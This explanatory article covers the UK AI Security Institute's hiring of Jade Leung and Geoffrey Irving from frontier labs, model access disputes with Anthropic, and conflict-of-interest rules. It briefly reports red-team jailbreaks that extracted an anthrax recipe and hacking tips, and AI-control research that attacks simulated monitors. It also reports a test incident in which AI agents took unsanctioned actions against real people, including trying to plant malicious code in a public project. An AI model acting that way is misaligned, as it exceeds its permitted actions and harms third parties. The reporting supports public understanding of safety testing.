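# Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind leaders in senior posts at the UK AI Safety Institute

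## How the institute came to hire from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to April 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to limit the danger. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Early on it hired two senior people from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable of these models. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. Both have since left those posts. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving for family reasons. Leung stepped back at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*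 (2026).

The two hires are in tension with the argument for having such an institute. In September 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), argued in its first progress report that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests for advanced AI, since otherwise the companies would be marking their own homework. But much of the relevant experience was inside those companies, so in 2023 it was hard for the government to find the testers it wanted, who would be independent of the labs and also understand their models.

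### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced the AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a tech investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, to chair it. The taskforce started with £100 million, and the government modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, with the same freedom to act quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

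In 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute, which would test the three companies' models, to that meeting.

Sunak launched the institute in November 2023 at the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Nine AI companies agreed there to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), turned the taskforce into the institute. The taskforce's researchers became the first staff, and Hogarth stayed as chair. The government undertook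 to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if the need remained.

The department gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its work was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. By February 2024 the institute had settled on four areas to test: misuse, chiefly whether a model makes chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier; effects on individuals and society; the ability to act autonomously, which includes copying itself and deceiving people; and the strength of safeguards. In a safeguards test in May 2026, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, got a refusal, and then sent it thousands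 of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe.

AISI has never had the power to block a model's release. The department wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Companies hand over their models voluntarily. In an interview for TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), Irving said that there might be "future developments on the regulatory side", and that pressure to work with the government had already led many companies to cooperate. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and announced nothing new for the institute.

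It is less clear how much the companies tell AISI about how they make their models. The New York Times reported in 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, while the institute claims on its *About* page to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be roughly true if companies share some information and withhold the rest. Either way, a tester that cannot demand documents has more use for staff who have worked inside a lab and know what to ask for.

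Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's website still names the old department.

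### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to join. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the taskforce's first report and wrote that this could not stay true if society was to cope with the pace of change.

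A recruitment drive alone could not remove the causes of the shortage. Only a handful of companies were training frontier models, so few people outside them could learn how to do it. Industry also had far more computing power than universities or the public sector. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Pay for machine-learning researchers had also risen sharply. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report that October that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. It named pay, the prestige of the labs and the chance to learn there as obstacles.

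Hogarth responded by running the taskforce as a "start-up inside government". It hired fast, and its chair reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, though it stayed inside the department and under the usual Treasury controls. It offered recruits early access to the companies' models, which several labs had promised in June, and a share of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer then being prepared at Bristol. Above all, it offered the work itself. Hogarth wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

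He measured progress by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 after eleven weeks, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. The measure is crude because it counts all frontier AI work equally, regardless of the employer or role, and leaves out experience in auditing or regulation. AISI treated it as its main indicator, which gave the institute a standing reason to recruit from the labs.

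AISI paid well for the civil service but poorly for the AI industry. Its first advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000. The Stack compared this with an average of about £39,000 for civil servants in London, and with a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. The gap with industry remained in May 2026, when staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, including a technical allowance, and many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

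The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing, a head of alignment and a research engineer whom the department hired for 24 months under an exception to normal recruitment rules. Appointments of that length suit people who expect to return to industry or research. The list dates from 2025, though, and does not show the terms on which Leung and Irving joined.

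Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* reported that the department counted 24 researchers and planned to triple the number. By May there were more than 30.

Two of the institute's three research directors in February 2024 were Oxford academics. Yarin Gal was a machine-learning researcher who kept his university post, and Chris Summerfield was a neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind in its early days. Among the other outside experts, David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, had already gone back to research and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had agreed to find other ways of collaborating. The institute was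 still short of people who had run teams inside a frontier lab. Leung and Irving had each done that, in quite different kinds of work.

### Leung: policy experience in a technology post

Leung had spent her career on AI governance. She finished a doctorate on the subject at Oxford in 2019 and also co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, then based at the university. She was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She then advised OpenAI on governance and policy and became its governance lead in June 2022. Her work there covered the regulation of frontier AI, safety protocols for the company's future systems, and international governance.

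None of this was model-building, though the title of chief technology officer might suggest it. It was still close to what AISI needed. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which GovAI lists among Jade Leung's publications, is about testing general-purpose systems for dangerous capabilities, which is more or less the institute's job. Someone with this background can judge what a test should look for and how a company is likely to use the result. Running the experiments takes other skills, so AISI also had to hire researchers and engineers.

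Leung spent some months in the organisation before she became chief technology officer, though profiles often say she joined in that post in October 2023. The taskforce announced her arrival on 30 October, days before the institute existed, and did not give her that title. Hogarth praised her as a "safety protocols pioneer" in his February report, also without using the title. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, lists her appointment as chief technology officer among the events since February.

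TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024) mentions that Leung took a big pay cut when she moved. She explained the move as a chance to shape how AI systems are governed. She wanted "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" to make the decisions, and thought that by definition this had to happen outside the organisations developing the models. This explains why she left a lab better than why she joined AISI, which did not make the decisions. It could not hold back a model, and could only advise ministers on the wider rules. Her argument is for a public authority with powers, and she may have hoped that the institute would become one or that its advice would carry weight without such powers.

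### Irving: a safety researcher leaves industry

Irving has a Stanford doctorate in computer science and worked on computational physics and geometry at several companies, including Pixar, before turning to AI. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists his later posts. At Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, he co-led a team that trained neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, which worked on the safety of advanced AI and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the same problems. He is best known for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges.

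Geoffrey Irving was a prized hire for AISI. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023, when the taskforce was first hiring, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute, which announced him as research director on 5 February 2024. He started in April after a break. It is unclear when he was promoted to chief scientist. AISI still listed him as a research director in May 2024, and his later account gives the order of the two titles but not the date of the change.

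Irving explained his reasons at much greater length than Leung did, in *Why I joined AISI*, a 2024 post for the institute's website. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Many approaches could work given enough time, in his view, but all of them still had major conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on them, and researchers had known about many of the open problems for years. If the research would not be ready in time, he thought someone had to get companies and governments to coordinate to allow more time for it.

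Irving wrote that most employees and leaders at the labs "mean well", but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. He told TIME that even labs that want to put safety before economic pressure cannot easily do so. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Irving thought governments had a key role because they can bring the risks into the open and help all the companies act more carefully together.

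He also considered where one more researcher would help most. He argued that safety work was short of people everywhere, and that technical work close to policy had the greatest shortage, especially of senior researchers. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him than had done so, though not all of them.

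The technical safety research Irving was giving up, done inside a lab, makes models safer but also speeds up AI progress overall. He had hoped that the safety benefit outweighed the acceleration and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he wrote in the post that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He was relieved to do work that he was confident was good on the whole.

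The post was also a recruiting notice, published on his employer's website and ending with an invitation to apply, so its praise of the institute deserves some skepticism. The reasons he gave are more credible because they match what he told TIME and fit the powers AISI had. It could inform governments and help companies coordinate without the authority to block a release. His reasons are less convincing on whether companies would coordinate, since a company under commercial pressure could read the government's findings and carry on.

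Irving's job was not fully defined when he accepted it. At a meeting while he was still deciding, he asked what he would work on, given that the institute already had people on evaluations. Somebody replied, "What do you think?" Irving wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

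## What Irving and Leung did in office, and where their influence stopped, 2024 to 2026

People who want governments to hire from frontier labs expect the recruits to attract other researchers, give ministers sound technical advice, get on well with the companies whose models the government wants to examine, and know how companies train and test models. Irving and Leung helped AISI to some extent in all four ways, but much of the evidence comes from Irving himself or from ministers thanking Leung as she left.

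### Safety cases and model tests

When Irving arrived, he worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He concentrated on loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A developer can argue that a weak model could not do severe harm even if it tried, and test results may be enough to support that. As models become more capable, the developer also has to show that the safeguards would hold or that the model has no harmful aims. Irving spent most of his time in 2024 mapping out such arguments for different techniques and levels of capability.

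AISI started a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving joined and later split it into several teams. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it did so because the risks were in different states. Companies already had safeguards against people using models to make biological weapons, so AISI could concentrate on breaking them. Loss of control was harder to study because experts disagreed about whether it was a plausible threat. AISI also began research on AI control, which means keeping a system in check even if its aims are somewhat wrong. No company had such defences at the time, so the researchers had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving was pleased but did not attribute this to AISI's research.

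Irving estimates that about 80% of his technical advice was at first narrow, on safety cases, and 20% was broad. The broad advice covered subjects such as the statistics of evaluations, forecasts of AI progress, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do in a test. Without good elicitation, a tester may rate a dangerous model as harmless. By the end, 20% of his advice was on alignment and 80% was spread across most of AISI's research teams. The figures are rough, but they suggest that the institute came to value him more for his judgement on many questions than for his specialism.

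That judgement drew partly on experience at DeepMind, where Irving's colleagues trained a chatbot called Sparrow in about 2022. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it would write racist poems. Irving gave this as one reason he is less confident than many people at the labs that good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another, a problem that someone who had only read about finished models might not have known to worry about.

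This kind of knowledge goes out of date, and Irving had not worked at one of the labs since the end of 2023. In the same 2026 interview, he described how Anthropic and OpenAI try to give their models a good character, but said he knew less about what DeepMind, his last employer in industry, was doing. Experience inside a lab can also narrow a researcher's view, and Irving later said his "AI lab blinders" had led him to underrate research outside the companies.

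Leung's contribution to testing is harder to identify. As chief technology officer, she oversaw the model evaluations. In a farewell notice in September 2026, the Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build AISI's technical research capability and programme of work, but the notice gives no example of a test she designed or a decision she took.

The tests are better documented. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times. Its red team, the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

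Many other people did this work. Xander Davies, who led the red team, came to AISI after Harvard. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams as deputy director of the research unit, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. In one recruitment notice, AISI described its Model Transparency team as led by Joseph Bloom and "advised by Geoffrey Irving". Irving probably had a similar advisory role in much of the institute's research.

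One of AISI's tests also went seriously wrong in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm and partly blamed its own set-up, in which the agents had open internet access and nobody was monitoring them live.

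### Attracting other researchers

AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in the two years after May 2024, to over 100. The institute has used its best-known recruits to attract others. It tells applicants on its home page that its staff include "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". It still quotes Irving praising it on its careers page, now as its former chief scientist.

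It is difficult to say how many people joined because of Irving or Leung, since AISI had the other attractions that Hogarth had advertised and nobody seems to have asked the staff which mattered most. One recruit's doubt in 2023 that the taskforce would ever get someone like Irving suggests that researchers notice who else has joined, but this is only one anecdote.

The evidence is firmer for researchers whom AISI funded but did not employ. Irving helped to launch the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on alignment and control, with over £15 million from AISI and partners in other governments, industry and philanthropy. He wrote on social media that he and AISI's Alignment Team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries, found about 100 very promising, and were £13–17 million short of the money to fund them. By June 2026 AISI had awarded over £27 million to more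 than 60 teams, so it had evidently raised much of the missing money.

Somebody had to separate the hundred good proposals from the other seven hundred, and a senior alignment researcher could help with that in a way a general official could not. Irving shared the work with the team, and he also used his public following to ask for the rest of the money.

### Advice to ministers and other governments

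The clearest example of Irving's policy advice dates from his first few days in the job. Officials asked him to comment on the wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, so that the technical details would be right. He then went to Seoul with the British delegation. The wording mattered because a government cannot enforce a voluntary promise. It can only point to the text, and a loosely defined technical term would make the promise easy for a company to evade.

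Irving did not say which words he changed, and he described his part as input to a text that others were negotiating. He wrote that he had seen "many examples" of technical research informing important policy choices, but he named only the Seoul wording and AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he said governments had taken up widely. He wrote that the rest happened behind the scenes, which is plausible for a government adviser, but outsiders cannot check it.

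Leung got much closer to the centre of government. On 15 August 2025 the government made her the prime minister's AI adviser while she remained chief technology officer. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and the technology secretary, and would divide her time between Downing Street and AISI.

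The new post was much broader. The government wanted her to help Britain gain from AI as well as prepare for its effects, and it tied the job to economic growth. She now helped to run the body that tests AI companies' models and also advised the prime minister on how to benefit from their products, which is an obvious ground for objection. The post also left her less time for the institute. That October, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that AISI was no longer her sole focus, when it had just changed its director and the department above it had changed its ministers.

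When Leung stepped down, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine" and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, said that Britain was better prepared for AI because of her. Ministers tend to be generous when someone leaves, and many people work on programmes this large. Still, the praise shows how far her job had moved from testing models, since none of the achievements Narayan listed, apart from building AISI itself, had much to do with safety.

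There is a little more outside evidence for Leung's influence abroad. In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and in 2026 Australia opened its own AI security centre. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others. Australia might have set up a centre anyway, since several other countries already had one.

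### Access to models

All of this depended on companies giving AISI access to their models, and at first some did not. Shortly before the July 2024 general election, the House of Commons science and technology committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models to test them before release. The MPs regarded this as a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, they wanted the next government to name the developers and publish their reasons for refusing.

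Access improved over the next two years, though the companies still had no legal duty to provide it. AISI lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources on its website, and it has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The companies let AISI's testers switch off some of the safety filters that ordinary users face, to measure what a model can do without them. In return, AISI tells the companies about weaknesses. Davies described companies trying to fix the problems his team found and then reporting back.

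AISI's best moment came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but kept the model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

No published account attributes AISI's access to Irving or Leung, although both were former colleagues of the labs' leaders. Irving had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and recalled arguing with him at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behaviour would survive as models grew. But Sunak had obtained the first promises from the companies before Irving arrived, and the companies had their own reasons to want skilled, free testing from a friendly government.

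Events later in 2026 showed that good relations with a company might not be enough to secure access to its models. In June the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. It later lifted the restrictions, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July. Then on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, as the Financial Times first reported. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) wrote for the news site Semafor that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would soon be the only place where governments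 reviewed frontier AI.

Anthropic gave no direct public answer. It had written in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute did test OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time.

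A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) summarised both reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official said the request was made "Because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

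Anthropic may therefore have had less choice than "declined" suggests. But the reports do not give the date the request reached the company, and a policy covering every model is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra unless US officials had finished with Astra first. Kelly (2026) counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

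On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep it, and The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change himself. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he would not promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

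A former lab employee can persuade a company that a test is competent and worth its engineers' time, but the dispute in September was between two governments, and a minister settled it. Narayan had said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it became the best way to protect the public, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Such a law might work on a company that wanted to sell its model in Britain, but it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

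### Departures and successors

Irving announced in May 2026 that he would move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit originally called Sequent, instead of returning to a frontier lab, and became its chief scientist. The other founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's Alignment Team and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment nonprofit. Resolution planned to raise an initial $100–150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

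The founders considered joining a lab instead, which would have given them easier access to models. They chose independence partly because they thought most safety research in the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, and partly because "We might need to yell" if they found that alignment was harder than the companies hoped. Irving has been outspoken since, telling 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down "now."

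He said he remained an adviser to AISI. But other members of its Alignment Team were also joining Resolution, so the reputation that had helped AISI attract researchers was now helping a competitor hire them.

Leung gave up her posts at Downing Street and AISI in September, for what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI, security advisor to the AI Taskforce (a newer body than the 2023 taskforce), and a part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. She can therefore still advise the government on AI security, but she no longer runs AISI's technical work.

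AISI had begun looking for a new technical leader in June, before Leung's move became public. Its advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year for someone to lead the institute jointly with its director. The duties, which combined much of what Irving and Leung had done, were setting the technical direction, dealing with the frontier labs and advising ministers. Candidates needed a substantial record of original research in frontier AI, a requirement Irving would easily have met but Leung, a governance specialist, probably would not. Neither AISI nor the government appears to have announced an appointment to the new post or to either of the old ones by early December. The government had also promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

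AISI's leaders now come more from government than from the labs. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became its director and Burnikell its chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology founder and longstanding government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

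## Conflicts of interest and company influence, from the first declarations to the Clifford case

A frontier lab has four possible ways to influence a public body that hires its former staff. The recruits may still own shares in the lab, or they may hope to work there again. They may also have absorbed its view of which risks matter. The body may also need the lab's consent to test anything, as AISI does, regardless of whom it hires. Britain's rules on conflicts of interest deal fairly well with shares, less well with future jobs, and hardly at all with the other two.

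### Shares in the companies under test

An official who owns part of a lab gains when its models do well. A record of what the official owned and which decisions they took at the time would be evidence of a conflict. In Britain, ministers' appointees declare their own interests and those of close family to the department, which then agrees safeguards with them. The usual safeguards are recusal (standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest) and divestment (selling or giving up the interest).

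When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, he held shares in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he divested three of the holdings and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, in Stability AI. He also gave up a stake in Faculty, another AI company, although it was outside the taskforce's scope. He agreed to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with outside interests.

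Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value rather than their value on the day of the sale, which prevented him from profiting from a rise in the company's value while he chaired the body that tested its models. The terms were looser for his main business, the venture capital firm Plural. He remained a general partner there and only had to stay out of its investment decisions on companies directly within AISI's scope.

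Matt Clifford, the investor who preceded Leung as the prime minister's AI adviser, joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct shareholdings, none in a frontier lab, and six private funds. When he became the prime minister's adviser in January 2025, he agreed to make no new investments in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure, and not to change the size of his existing holdings without approval from the department's top official. He also had to recuse himself from all public procurement decisions and try to sell his stake in Faculty, which he did.

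Clifford mostly froze his investments, while Hogarth sold the relevant ones. A freeze stops an adviser from buying shares on inside knowledge, but he still gains if government policy raises the value of what he already owns. That may be tolerable in an adviser with dozens of small holdings, but it would be much harder to defend in someone who tested the models of a company he partly owned.

The public learned of these terms late. The landing page for Hogarth's declaration shows that DSIT first published it on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair. DSIT had published Clifford's eight days earlier, more than a year after he began representing the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit. Outsiders therefore could not check either man's interests during AISI's first eleven months.

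No comparable public declaration is known for Leung or Irving, but the lack of one is not evidence that either held shares in a lab. DSIT (2024) publishes registers for members of its boards and committees and for people ministers appoint directly, usually to short advisory roles. Hogarth and Clifford were direct appointees, whereas Leung and Irving had staff posts at AISI. It is unclear which disclosure system applied to Leung once she also advised the prime minister.

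Officials' interests are generally hard to look up. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, recommended that the Cabinet Office make these interests easier for the public to find and understand, as Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*. The institute tests a handful of companies, so a short published statement from each senior recruit would settle whether they hold shares in them, with little effort.

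### Hope of a future job

An official may also go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire them. One decision rarely proves this, since there is usually an innocent explanation. Researchers instead compare many decisions by officials who later moved to industry with those of colleagues who did not.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms the examiners might plausibly have wanted to join. As a result, the patent office issued worse patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

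*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found a different pattern among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. It followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the commission had been tougher on average. For example, they recovered a larger share of the losses as damages and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. The study found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

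The difference probably depends on what a future employer can see of someone's work. A patent examiner can please a firm by granting its patent, while a trial lawyer shows skill by winning cases. AISI's red team is closer to the lawyers, because a researcher who breaks a lab's safeguards demonstrates the ability the lab would hire for. A senior official who advises ministers on regulation has more opportunity to help a company by being lenient.

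Both studies are about people leaving for industry, so neither measures whether people who come from industry favour their old employers. The findings apply to Irving and Leung only so far as they might have wanted to return to industry. Neither of them went back to a lab on leaving AISI, which counts slightly against the idea that hopes of a lab job guided their work, though either could still return.

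The main safeguard is the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which limit the jobs that civil servants may take after leaving government. The rules cover both permanent and fixed-term staff, and last two years for senior civil servants and normally one year for everyone else. Officials below the top grades have to apply for approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years or have seen its competitors' sensitive information. Senior AISI staff who joined a frontier lab would very likely meet at least one of these conditions.

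The government has closed the independent committee that used to vet the most senior cases. According to *ACOBA's closure*, the Civil Service Commission took over the committee's work on officials on 13 October 2025. The commission now advises on the two highest tiers, and the prime minister decides. For other civil servants, the department decides, which puts a good deal of trust in the leaver's colleagues. Permanent secretaries, who head departments, normally wait at least three months before starting an outside job, and the longest possible wait for anyone is two years. The rules also allow bans on lobbying and on particular kinds of work.

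Two moves from DSIT to Anthropic in 2025 show how much the conditions can vary, though DSIT does not list either person as AISI staff. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and joined Anthropic's policy division on 18 March. DSIT barred her for three months from engaging with the government and for a year from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit, but allowed her to work on all aspects of an agreement the company had recently made with the government.

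James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. He had to keep government information confidential and, until he left, stay out of relevant commercial discussions, but DSIT imposed no waiting period or specific lobbying ban. An engineer may well need fewer restrictions than a policy official. But one day is too short for information to go out of date, so the safeguard depends almost entirely on him keeping his promise of confidentiality.

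The government can do little if somebody breaks such a promise. Allott reported that the Ethics and Integrity Commission had called the lack of meaningful sanctions a weakness of the rules. The commission heard that the rules would not be legally enforceable without criminal penalties. It suggested exploring sanctions, including against the companies that hire former officials, but warned that a harsher system could deter talented people from joining the public sector. That would hurt AISI more than most public bodies, since it recruits people who expect to return to industry.

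The Civil Service Commission opened its own consultation on the rules in June 2026. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, reported that the Commission's review would conclude by autumn. The Commission asked, among other things, whether contractual obligations could make people comply. For AISI, a clause agreed when a researcher joins would at least be settled before the researcher starts negotiating with a new employer.

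### The Clifford case

In September 2026 Clifford lost his post as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) over his appointment to a frontier lab. ARIA is separate from AISI and spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. Clifford was an investor and government adviser who moved to a lab, whereas Irving and Leung left labs for the government.

McDonald (2026), the science minister, described the sequence of events in a letter to MPs. Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. They assessed whether safeguards could manage the conflict, real or perceived, well enough for him to stay as ARIA's chair. In August they agreed that he would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would gain no advantage from information he had obtained through ARIA. The department's interim top official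 approved the terms.

Clifford announced his job at Anthropic on 2 September. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America as managing director for international affairs, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Anthropic maintained that the job would not conflict with his position at ARIA, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*.

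Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, disagreed. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information, "intentional or otherwise". She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

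Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new role to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Both accounts could be true if nobody told him to go but the criticism made staying unattractive.

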